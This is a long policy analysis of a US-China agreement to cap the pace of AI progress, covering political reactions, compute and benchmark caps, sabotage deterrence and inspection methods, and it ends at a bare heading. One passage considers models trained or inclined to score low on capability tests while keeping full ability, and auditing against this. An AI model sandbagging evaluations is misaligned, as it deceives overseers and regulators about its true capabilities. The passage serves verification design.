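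In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on his own company and its rivals to slow down. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he promised to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic's internal systems and asked for an antitrust exemption so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Trump rejected the idea within days, saying that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He said guardrails were possible but that "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen.

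Other senior Republicans made similar arguments. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the companies to be accountable for what they built, but also wanted to stay ahead of China. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged major safety legislation or global cooperation unlikely until a serious incident occurred.

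The Chinese government's first response was cool. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reported that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, warned that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" served nobody's interest. A day later he sounded more receptive. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he called for prompt safeguards to stop AI getting out of control and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum. He neither endorsed nor ruled out a slowdown.

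Commentators in the state-run *Global Times* were more hostile. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, noted that Amodei had also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the output of a better one. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that no company would actually slow down itself. Amodei's worries may be sincere, but Chinese officials can see that his measures together would tend to preserve the American lead.

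Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described it as a channel for discussing safety. The dialogue commits neither country to a limit, but most proposals for an agreement assume that such a channel exists.

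### How far ahead the United States is

In August, the AI Futures Project estimated the American lead at four to eight months. More recent estimates are slightly larger. Dan Wang, who studies Chinese industry, wrote on November 12 in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* that American laboratories were six to nine months ahead and that the United States had roughly seven times as much computing capacity as China. Two weeks later, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be as much as nine months, and cited export controls and action against distillation among the causes.

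Chinese publications prefer to measure the gap by performance. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the best Chinese models were only about 3 percent behind, the smallest gap on record. Qi cites a figure of 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index.

The two kinds of estimate can both be right. Kimi K3 trailed by five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in July, which was a gap of 3 percent but also about four months of progress at the recent pace. The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. Months of delay and numbers of chips are better measures of bargaining power, and by both the American lead remains substantial and may have grown since the summer.

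### Slowing down alone for a while

In reply to Sacks, the AI Futures Project argues that the United States can safely slow down alone for a limited time, and can speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up after an American halt, which implies that Chinese companies would move at between a third and two-thirds of their present speed without new American models and methods to learn from. If the lead is six to nine months and Chinese progress slowed by half, catching up would take 12 to 18 months.

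The Trump administration also believes that China relies on American models. In April it accused China and other countries of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil them, according to Defense One (2026). But estimates of how much this matters vary, and MIRI's researchers think an American pause would gain only around six months.

Weak security strengthens the case for slowing down. If American companies raced to build AI that outperforms people, but Chinese hackers promptly stole it, the United States would have gained very little. Companies that slowed down while improving their security might have a larger lead when it mattered most. The AI Futures Project also hopes that China would adopt similar rules voluntarily, since it has its own reasons to want AI to be safe.

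Much depends on whether Washington would notice in time that China was catching up. Officials would have to judge the progress of secretive companies to within a few months, then persuade American regulators to lift restrictions they had recently imposed. The lead is also limited, and a year of it used in 2027 might not be available in 2029. At best, the reply supports a short domestic slowdown. A rate cap lasting a decade or more would need China's agreement.

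### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, rejects both an agreed halt and an open race for dominance. It argues that armed forces want the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a halt, and that without reliable inspection each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. A national project to reach superintelligence first would also fail, in its view, because satellites could see the data centres and China would not wait to find out whether the project succeeded.

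*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which each power would threaten to disable any rival project that might bring dominance or escape human control. A power could begin with spying and covert tampering, then move to open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems, and finally to missile strikes on data centres. The builders could do little to protect themselves. Putting a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and hackers and disloyal staff could still reach it.

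Under MAIM, a country could keep a lead as long as it was not large enough to frighten its rival. The two sides would not have to agree on a growth rate, but they would need to know roughly how large a lead would provoke a strike. If progress were steady, there might never be an obvious moment to strike. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore recommend that states make their likely responses clear, build data centres far from cities and use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They also suggest formal understandings against fortifying data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that restricted missile defences, so even this alternative to a treaty would work better with some agreements.

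The bargaining model gives a further reason for caution. Sabotage that reliably stopped a project would prevent the power shift. But the less a rival would lose by attacking, the smaller the yearly shift that a deal can cover. MAIM keeps the peace if the threat of sabotage deters the leader from starting a dangerous project. If the leader doubts the threat and goes ahead, its rival has a strong reason to attack and would lose little by doing so.

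Plan A borrows this idea by having the two countries put their data centres where the other could destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, doubts that either would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works when fear of retaliation stops both sides from firing. Under Plan A, a country that caught its rival cheating would have to attack, knowing that retaliation would destroy its own data centres and AI-run factories. China might prefer to race from behind instead. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the punishment without human approval, which would make the threat more believable but leave nobody able to stop a mistake.

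### Equal growth from unequal starting points

A common growth rate, though it looks fair, widens the absolute gap between a leader and a follower. Davidson puts the division of the world's AI compute before Plan A's deal at 80 percent for the United States, 8 percent for China and 12 percent for everyone else. If the American stock starts at 80 units and the Chinese stock at 8, and both grow by 58 percent a year, then after five years the United States has about 800 units and China has about 80. The ratio is still ten to one, but the gap has grown from 72 units to about 720.

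The cap also makes the follower take longer to reach the leader's current level. At 58 percent growth a year, China needs five years to reach the amount of compute that the United States has today. If both countries' compute grew fivefold a year, China would need only 17 months. A slower pace makes a lead less valuable if the follower stays a fixed number of months behind, for instance because it can copy published methods. If both sides' chip stocks grow at the same permitted rate, however, a slower pace does not make the lead less valuable, because the ratio between them stays fixed and the follower is more months behind.

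China therefore has reason to think a common rate would make its inferiority permanent. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* quotes two commentators, Yishan and Prakash, who think China would refuse any deal that kept it behind. Yishan thinks China might accept equality, but Prakash adds that the United States will insist on staying ahead, in which case no terms would suit both. The essay is less pessimistic, because such deals have often looked impossible until circumstances became desperate enough, but it expects the United States to want a lot in return for equality.

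If the United States grew by 58 percent a year and China by 100 percent, China would catch up in about ten years. But small differences in growth can also put one side far ahead. In Scott Alexander's example in Astral Codex Ten, the American economy grows 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy 100 percent, so the ratio of American to Chinese output rises about ninefold in ten years. China would be about a thousand times richer than at the start, but much poorer relative to the United States.

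Suppose the two economies start equal and each country's chance of winning a war matches its share of their combined output. China's chance would fall from 50 percent to about 10 percent in ten years, though never by more than 6 percentage points in one year. Krainin's sum peaks at 0.97 if δ is 0.95, so a deal is just possible, but it reaches 1.05 if δ is 0.97, and then no deal can hold.

A general slowdown would help here even if the American economy kept growing one and a half times as fast as its rival's. If the two economies grew at 15 and 10 percent a year, the ratio of their sizes would rise by only 56 percent in a decade.

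### Equalisation as surrender

Under Plan A, both countries raise the ceiling on capability together, but their shares of the world's compute change greatly, so the ratio between them changes too.

| | Before the deal | 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80 percent | 35 percent |
| China | 8 percent | 20 percent |
| Rest of the world | 12 percent | 45 percent |

The American advantage over China in compute falls from ten to one to less than two to one. The United States would not be short of chips, since Davidson calculates that total compute grows about ten-thousandfold between 2030 and 2040. American compute would grow more than 4,000-fold, or roughly 130 percent a year on average, while China's would grow 25,000-fold, or roughly 175 percent a year. Most of the share the United States gives up goes to countries other than China, many of which might be American allies.

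Alexander thinks an "enforced tie" would appeal to China because China is currently losing. Washington might see it as surrender for the same reason. If a country's chance of winning equals its share of the two rivals' combined compute, the deal would cut the American chance from 0.91 to 0.64. The United States would then be the declining state, and with δ at 0.95 Krainin's sum would be 1.01, slightly too high for a deal to hold. The formula is only an illustration, but there is a real risk that a concession large enough to reassure the follower would be more than the leader would accept.

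Besides doubting the threat to destroy data centres, Davidson worries that the agreement could fail after China has caught up. Because companies would have to publish their methods, China would have gained technical knowledge as well as chips, and it already has a stronger industrial base. He thinks China could then win the race and might establish a worldwide dictatorship. If the two countries destroyed each other's data centres, the chips they kept in storage would restore the old ten-to-one ratio, but China would keep what it had learned. Davidson still thinks Plan A reduces the danger of losing control of AI by more than it increases the danger of Chinese dominance, but he would like a version that better preserves the present balance between the two countries.

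### Permits by population or by existing stock

Any limit on total chips or robots requires a rule for dividing the permitted amount between countries. The two obvious rules favour different sides, and a country may prefer one rule for chips and the other for robots.

| Rule | AI compute | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to existing stock | The United States gets about ten times as much as China | China keeps its present lead |
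| In proportion to population | China gets about four times as much as the United States | China still gets more, but its lead shrinks |

The United States would want the first rule for compute, and China would want the second. But the United States would object to the first rule for robots, because China already has far more of them. Each government could therefore demand one rule for chips and the other for robots. They would also have to agree on what counts as a robot.

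In theory, the two countries could compromise by counting stock and population equally, which would give the United States about 55 percent of their combined compute. Plan A's division for 2040 gives it 64 percent. A country could buy more permits under a cap-and-trade system for compute like the one Rodriguez and Cox describe, but the first allocation would still decide who paid whom. At Plan A's price of about $200,000 a permit, the American allowance of 80 million robots in 2032 would be worth about $16 trillion.

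*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for leaving such questions to each country's bargaining power. If so, chips bought before the talks would give a country both more bargaining power and a claim to future permits. A government that expected a limit in 2029 would have good reason to build as fast as it could until then. Negotiators could remove part of that incentive by basing permits on the chips each country held in some earlier year, but the choice of year would favour whichever country was further ahead at the time.

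## What the limit would have to measure

Two governments have to agree on what to count before they can divide an allowance. Nobody can measure power directly, so negotiators would have to choose a proxy for it.

| Quantity under the cap | What it tracks | What escapes it | A way to comply without slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per training run | The size of the largest single run | Better methods and data | Train a small model on a larger one's output |
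| Total research compute | How many experiments a company can run | Ideas from published research | Record research as customer service |
| Chip stock | How much AI a country can train and run | Better methods and more efficient use | Move chips from customers to research |
| Benchmark scores | What finished models can do in tests | Untested skills and the number of copies running | Keep the best model unreleased |
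| Age or capability of research models | How much AI speeds up its own development | Human research | Run many more copies of a permitted model |

### Counting compute

Compute per run has the clearest definition, and developers can estimate it before they start. But they can make large advances without increasing it. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, which it had released about six months earlier. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, it did so by concentrating on post-training, the later stage that refines a model's skills, and applying it to a smaller model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, found that the gap between the two models equalled about a year of frontier progress. A cap on the size of runs would not have delayed that advance.

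A developer can also save compute by distilling a large model into a small one. According to the Epoch AI essay on methods, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. Developers usually count only the compute used to train the small model, so an agreement would also have to count the compute used to produce the teacher and the training data. Distillation mostly helps a developer match an existing model, so it would benefit a follower more than the leader.

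Final training runs are a small part of AI research, and by one estimate they used about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. This is a main reason why *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (felipecalerof, June 2026) proposes limiting total research compute, including experiments and failed runs. A company might evade this limit by splitting itself into several firms or by recording research compute as compute used to serve customers. Such false records are becoming easier to keep because more research now consists of running AI models that write code, which looks much like serving a customer. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to such work had grown a hundredfold in six months (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

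A cap on the chip stock covers all of these uses, and it is the only compute measure that also reflects how many AI systems a country can run. But it doesn't control what the chips do. A country that raised the share of its compute used for research from 20 to 60 percent would triple its research without adding any chips. The capacity to run AI agents has also grown much faster than total computing capacity, so a cap on the total could miss much of that growth.

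### Adding the gain from better methods

A cap on compute cannot set the pace of progress by itself, because methods also improve. If the cap lets compute grow 1.58 times a year and methods improve threefold a year, effective compute grows about 1.58 × 3 = 4.7 times a year. A thousandfold increase in effective compute then takes about four and a half years, compared with fifteen if only compute grew.

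The effect on bargaining can be just as large. In the earlier illustration, a state's chance of winning equalled its share of the two rivals' total compute, and increasing its own compute by 58 percent raised that chance from 0.30 to 0.40. If its methods also improved threefold while its rival made no progress of any kind, its chance would reach 0.67. That is a shift of 0.37, but a deal could cover a shift of at most about 0.13. Equal improvements in methods on both sides would cancel out.

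Threefold is near the low end of recent estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) derives that figure from the falling prices of open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites it alongside a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is sixfold, but their results ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold, depending on which family of models they used to estimate the value of extra compute. Epoch AI's guess from February 2026 is tenfold. The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given level of capability. That figure is a better guide to how fast followers can catch up than to how fast the frontier moves.

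Some of this progress may depend on growing compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known innovations from a small model one at a time to measure how much compute each saved. Most gave modest savings that did not depend on the size of the run, and together they saved less than a factor of ten. Two changes saved much more in larger runs. These were the move to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. On a logarithmic scale, they account for 88 percent of the gains between 2012 and 2023 that the researchers could reconstruct. The result relies on long extrapolations and leaves out reasoning models. If it is broadly right, a limit on compute would also slow progress in methods, partly because researchers often cannot tell whether an idea works until they try it at scale. For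 example, training a model to reason step by step would probably have achieved little with a system as small as GPT-2.

The last column of the next table shows how much this could matter. It assumes that when compute growth falls from fivefold to 1.58-fold a year, 88 percent of the logarithmic gain from methods shrinks in proportion to the logarithm of compute growth. A yearly gain of g then becomes about g^0.37. A cap could not slow the gain from methods much more than this, because part of the benefit of a new design arrives immediately, whatever the size of the run.

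| Estimated yearly gain from methods | Growth in effective compute if the cap does not affect methods | Growth if methods depend heavily on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (*The Price of Progress*) | 4.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 9.5 times | 3.1 times |
| 10 times (Epoch AI) | 16 times | 3.7 times |
| 60 times (MIRI) | 95 times | 7 times |

Even the lowest figure in the table is well above the 1.58 that the cap allows for compute. The two sides would also struggle to agree on how fast methods were improving, because the answer depends on which model they use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models with the same modern design. The efficiency of these models rises 63 percent a year relative to the old LSTM design, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so by that comparison the yearly improvement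 is zero. An agreement that adjusted its compute limit for better methods would have to name a reference model, and that choice could determine whether a country was in breach.

Automated research could make compute an even poorer guide to the pace of progress. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that once each extra point on the Epoch index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent, AI progress would keep accelerating even if training compute, staff and other outside inputs stopped growing. They put the figure at about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising. Past the 15 percent threshold, progress could speed up under an unchanged limit on training compute. A cap on research compute would restrain progress more, if experiments remained a bottleneck.

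### A yearly limit on test scores

A limit on capability would cover gains from every source. Suppose governments let the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by 7 points a year, half the recent pace. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174, according to Epoch AI. That release would use 5 of the 7 points. Other companies could match it but go only 2 points higher before the following November.

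If the same limit had started with GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, the record could not have passed 157 for a year. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro would have broken the limit in March 2026, with a score of about 158.5. Because scores rise in jumps, negotiators would have to decide whether unused points carry over. They would also have to decide whether the limit applies to the world record, to each country or to each company. A limit on the world record could start a new race every year, since the first company to finish a model could use most of that year's allowance.

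The scores are also too imprecise for such a tight limit. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9 that is almost as wide as a year's allowance. Adding new results can also change old scores. The score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rose from 166 in September 2026 to 169 by November, although the model was the same. In September it was four points ahead of the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that another index showed the two performing similarly. A release could therefore use more than half of the year's allowance on one index and almost none of it on another.

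Seven points a year is also not very slow. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth about 15 points, so 7 points a year corresponds to effective compute growing by a factor of about 2.9 each year. Holding that growth to 58 percent a year would require a limit of only three points a year, and Claude Fable 5.2 would have used more than a year and a half's allowance.

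Equal gains on the index may not mean equal gains in power. A four-point gain is about three and a half months of progress at the recent pace. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as a significant jump in cyber capability that meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk. A rival's armed forces would worry much more about those four points than about four points gained mainly in mathematics.

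A single score also hides differences between skills. In September, GPT-6 Astra led the general index, but Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher in software engineering, by 167 to 164. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that Anthropic's models have shown this pattern for most of their history. A developer could stay under a general limit by neglecting subjects its government does not care about. A model built only for hacking might score low overall. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI could improve very quickly at narrow tasks such as optimising algorithms while progress in most economic work stayed slow. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics, software and cyber skills, and an agreement could set a limit for each.

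### When scores stop measuring ability

Scores on some of the hardest tests are already at or near the maximum. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. The next model cannot score higher on ExploitBench, even if it is much more dangerous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI is improving faster than the tests used to measure it.

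Developers now tune their models to score well, but a cap would give them a reason to make the models score badly. A company could train a model to fail tests of AI research while keeping its full ability for internal use. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, and one that had learned to associate high scores with restrictions might underperform without anyone intending it. A low score would then be weak evidence of what the model can do outside the test.

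The AI Futures Project suggests giving a model further training on AI research tasks before testing it. A little practice should bring out a skill the model already has, while a model that lacks the skill should improve more slowly. Automated auditors would also search the company's research records for training meant to lower the scores. This seems promising, but extra training can teach a model new skills as well as reveal hidden ones, so the two governments would have to agree beforehand on how much training was fair.

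Private benchmarks, whose questions the companies never see, would make it harder to prepare a model to score artificially high or low. They are more awkward between rival states than within one country, because the questions could reveal what the people who wrote them know. A good test of a model's ability to find submarines, for example, would reveal a great deal about how its writers find them.

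Public indexes also miss models that companies have not released. A company could use its strongest model for its own research and release a weaker one each year, so that the indexes rose steadily while its best models improved much faster. The AI Futures Project therefore wants auditors to see test results for internal models, which helps only if the auditors know the models exist.

Even honest scores could reveal a change of pace too late. When Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of progress, their method usually detected it within two to three months. If the pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, models would gain 7 points in three months and use up the whole hypothetical allowance before the alarm. The method also gave false alarms in 38 percent of simulations in which nothing had changed, so a government that treated an alarm as proof of cheating would often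 be wrong. When the researchers applied the method to real models, they found that progress had sped up 1.95 times in spring 2024, just under the doubling that would have triggered an alarm. They recommend using the method, together with other evidence, to prompt an investigation.

### Older models for AI research

A rule that lets companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research needs less testing, because a model's age is easier to check than its abilities. But it does not set a growth rate. If human researchers and larger training runs kept raising the frontier by 14 points a year, the permitted research models would improve just as fast, nine months behind. A company could also give an old model better tools or run many more copies of it, so the rule would restrict a country with plentiful chips less than one with few.

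The AI Futures Project mentions an alternative that would ban models above a set index score from AI research, whatever their age. That would stop companies from using steadily better models, but all the difficulties of testing would return.

### Combining chips and tests

Early readers of Nardo's proposal suggested that governments adjust a compute cap with a basket of benchmarks, but the adjustments would have to be drastic. To hold effective compute to 58 percent growth in a year when methods improved threefold, governments would have to cut permitted compute to 1.58 / 3 = 53 percent of the previous year's level. If methods improved tenfold, the cut would be to 16 percent. Even the looser limit of 7 index points would keep compute almost flat in the first case and reduce it to 29 percent in the second. Governments that wanted companies to keep building larger models would have to restrict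 research as well, or accept faster progress overall.

The basket would also need regular changes, because developers could otherwise put their effort into subjects it left out. If officials added a subject only after someone had mastered it, the record would show a sudden leap. Officials could reduce this problem by testing general models on each new subject early and using those low scores as the starting point. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also uses several measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's task lengths and a combined mathematics index.

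The best of these options for keeping power shifts small is probably a limit on each country's total AI compute that tightens when tests find a jump in militarily important skills, such as hacking, locating submarines or automating AI research. Total compute reflects both the size of the models a country can train and the number it can run, and the limit would still constrain both countries if they disagreed about a test. The tests would cover some of what a count of chips leaves out, and they should compare the two countries as well as track the frontier. This combination would still fail if one country found a much better method and kept it secret.

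Better data from companies would improve any of these measures. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast efficiency is rising in their laboratories, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers, and what share of technical advances AI now produces. Repeating Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with much larger models would show how much a compute limit also slows improvements in methods.

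Evidence on the link between scores and power is the least developed. Governments could have successive models attack the same defended computer networks, or look for submarines in the same sonar recordings, and record how often each succeeded. That would begin to show how much a year of progress changes what a state could achieve by force, although each government would have strong reasons to keep its results secret.

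## Whether cheating could be detected in time

A limit of this kind can keep the peace only if each government can tell whether the other is complying. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro explain why. Most large, rapid power shifts come from a decision to arm, and the new weapons take time to build. If a rival can see a build-up, the threat of a preventive attack deters states from starting one, so neither side arms or attacks. If a state can hide the work, it may hope to finish before anyone can stop it. Knowing this, its rival may attack on suspicion, even if the state is building nothing.

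Debs and Monteiro's example is the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, which the US government justified by citing weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. They also find that states are more likely to launch preventive attacks on innocent rivals when such attacks are more effective. A government that thought it could easily disable a rival's data centres would need less evidence before trying.

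In the bargaining model, a small suspicion of cheating may be enough to make a state attack. Suppose the declining state receives 65 percent of the benefit each year, but its rival may be secretly building AI that would raise the rival's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.7 next year. With the earlier values, attacking now is worth 12.6 to the declining state, while peace is worth 13 if the rival is honest and 7.7 if it is cheating. Attacking is therefore the better choice if the declining state puts the chance of cheating above about 7.5 percent. Better terms would let the state tolerate more doubt, since the threshold would be about 22 percent if it received 70 percent of the benefit.

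Inspections can remove much of that doubt. If the declining state starts with a suspicion of 20 percent, and an inspection that would catch nine violations in ten finds nothing, its suspicion falls below 3 percent. But inspections can also mislead. Suppose the initial suspicion is only 5 percent and the same inspection raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the cases where nothing is wrong. An alarm would then raise suspicion to 49 percent, enough to make an attack look worthwhile, even though about half of such alarms would be false. The two governments would need a fast way to investigate an alarm before either acted on it.

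### From the chip factory to the data centre

Inspectors would have to locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, check what declared data centres are doing and search for undeclared ones.

Most existing chips are easy to find. About 99 percent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox. The biggest data centres use as much electricity as a power station produces. Each country could register its chips by owner and location, and inspectors could check the register against the customer records of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and TSMC, which makes them. Scher and colleagues would add compulsory reporting, police and intelligence work, monitoring of power consumption, short-notice inspections and protection for whistleblowers.

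Sales records will not account for every chip, because smugglers already move AI chips on a large scale despite American export controls. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines whether regulators could use technical means to check where a chip is. The immediate purpose is to enforce those export controls, but an agreement between rivals would also require a way to check where chips are.

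New chips are easier to control because so few companies can design or make them. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes how, under Plan A, these companies would supply only licensed customers while auditors from both countries watched the factories. He notes that a similar system already exists and that the deal would mainly tighten it and let both sides take part. If the two governments capped the growth of each country's chip stock, they could rely on control of the factories for much of the enforcement as well as the checking.

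Existing and new chips would then go to licensed data centres open to the other side's auditors. Verification becomes technically difficult at this stage, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one.

One answer is to make some data centres physically unsuited to training. Racks of chips that train a model together must exchange enormous updates to its internal numbers, while serving customers mostly involves sending short questions and answers. Engineers could therefore remove the fast network between racks and limit traffic on the remaining connections. At a limit of 10 megabytes a second, one full update to a model with a trillion internal numbers would take more than a day to leave a rack, even at one byte per number. Engineers could also erase each rack's memory at intervals and reload only approved models. According to hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*, Plan A's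 opening pause would probably rely on this kind of inference-only operation.

Finding undeclared sites depends more on traditional intelligence. Satellite images, electricity records and purchases of cooling equipment can reveal a large project, and so can the people working on it. Because a secret project needs skilled researchers as well as chips, Scher and colleagues would use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance with their proposed ban on some research. Small sites would be the hardest to find.

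### Checking the work without reading it

A data centre's traffic contains customers' conversations, commercial secrets and perhaps military secrets, so no government would hand it to a rival. To avoid this problem, researchers have designed a scheme that gives inspectors evidence that they cannot read but that the owner cannot later change.

Devices called network taps record what enters and leaves the racks. The owner keeps the recording and gives inspectors a signed hash, a short code calculated from the data. If anyone altered the data, the hash would no longer match. Inspectors later pick some records at random. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the owner then enters those records into a secure environment that outputs only an answer in an agreed format. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that isolated computers there repeat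 the calculation and check that the result matches. The system could distinguish training from inference or confirm that a data centre was running only approved models.

Random checks are powerful because false records are hard to hide in a large sample. If a fraction f of the records is false and inspectors check n of them, their chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1 percent of the records are false, 300 checks give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. If only 0.1 percent are false, they need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. Inspectors therefore need to repeat only a tiny part of the work, provided that the taps miss nothing and the owner's system can reproduce its results exactly. Thinking Machines, an AI company, reports that making its calculations reproducible reduces performance by about 5 percent.

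Repeating a calculation shows that the data centre ran the program its owner declared, but not whether the agreement allows that program. Someone still has to define the difference between training and permitted use. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could in principle show that a calculation followed the rules without revealing its contents. In one experiment with very small models, producing the proof took over a million times as long as the original calculation, though inspectors would need proofs for only a small sample of calculations.

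Resident auditors with the employee-level access already proposed for American companies could examine what instruments miss by reading internal records and asking staff about unexplained work. The AI Futures Project thinks that, for domestic rules, interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to verify how companies divide their compute, if the penalties for lying were harsh. Under an agreement between rival states, however, auditors would learn research methods that the host country wanted to protect. Plan A reduces this problem by requiring companies to publish those methods. Publication would also make an unexplained jump in a model's abilities more suspicious, but it would give the methods to any covert project too.

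### What is ready

David wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (Somerville, December 1, 2026) that the technical tools for verification were not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen, which would make an agreement much easier to accept. These tools matter even more for a rate cap, because training is supposed to continue under it.

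| Method | State in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records, satellites and intelligence | In use for other purposes | Small or scattered sites |
| Security functions inside chips | Some are already common | Resistance to tampering by a government that owns the chip |
| Checks on chip location | Proposed for export controls | Adoption by both countries |
| Network taps | Designs | Full demonstrations and mass production |
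| Inference-only data centres | Designs and early tests of parts | Evidence that they stop frontier-scale training |
| Repeating random samples of work | Research | An agreed test for forbidden programs |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Small experiments | Cost |
| Resident auditors | Feasible now within one country | Access that a rival would accept |
| Compulsory publication of research | Proposal | Consent from the country with the best methods |

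Alexander thinks the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one to two years to prepare. This seems possible for the simpler parts, but several have not passed basic tests. In an early trial of memory erasure, erasing one rack took about a day and left some of its memory unerased. nacicankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unresolved questions about copying optical signals inside data centres and making enough suitable hardware. It recommends starting with a demonstration in an existing data centre converted to inference only.

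Building equipment that American and Chinese engineers both trust is harder than paying for it. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that each new data centre would cost an extra 0.1 to 1 percent. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, who come from both countries and elsewhere, treat human oversight, mathematical proof and monitoring of infrastructure as complementary approaches. They find that some mechanisms are more mature than others and that practical arrangements need more testing with governments and companies.

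Because every detection method has gaps, designers usually recommend using several that work independently. If three independent methods each missed 30 percent of violations, fewer than 3 percent would escape all three. More would escape if the methods shared a weakness, such as reliance on the same incomplete list of data centres.

### Measuring how much training takes place

Under a halt, inspectors only have to establish that nobody is training a frontier model, and an inference-only data centre is physical evidence of compliance. Under a rate cap on training, the same data centres can legally train models, so inspectors have to measure how much training they do.

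A count of chips gives only an upper limit. Suppose 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, spend 90 days on a training run. At full speed they would perform

10^5 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6 = 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40 percent of their maximum speed, the run totals 3.1 × 10^26 operations. At full speed, it would total 2.5 times as many, a difference equal to two years of growth at 58 percent a year. Inspectors who knew only the number of chips and the dates could not tell these two cases apart. They would need records of the work itself, and would have to add up the computation from runs that used several sites or companies.

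Slower permitted growth requires more accurate measurements. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a 20 percent error in measuring it equals about six weeks of progress. If it grows 58 percent a year, the same error equals nearly five months. A country that exceeded its allowance by that much might not threaten its rival immediately, but neither side could be sure who was ahead.

Errors also build up if inspectors measure only each year's additions. If they record growth of 58 percent a year when it is really 70 percent, after ten years the country would have about twice the compute that its rival believed it had. Inspectors could prevent this by recounting the whole stock every year. Chips are easier to recount than completed training runs, which supports a cap on total compute.

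### A hidden 1.5 percent

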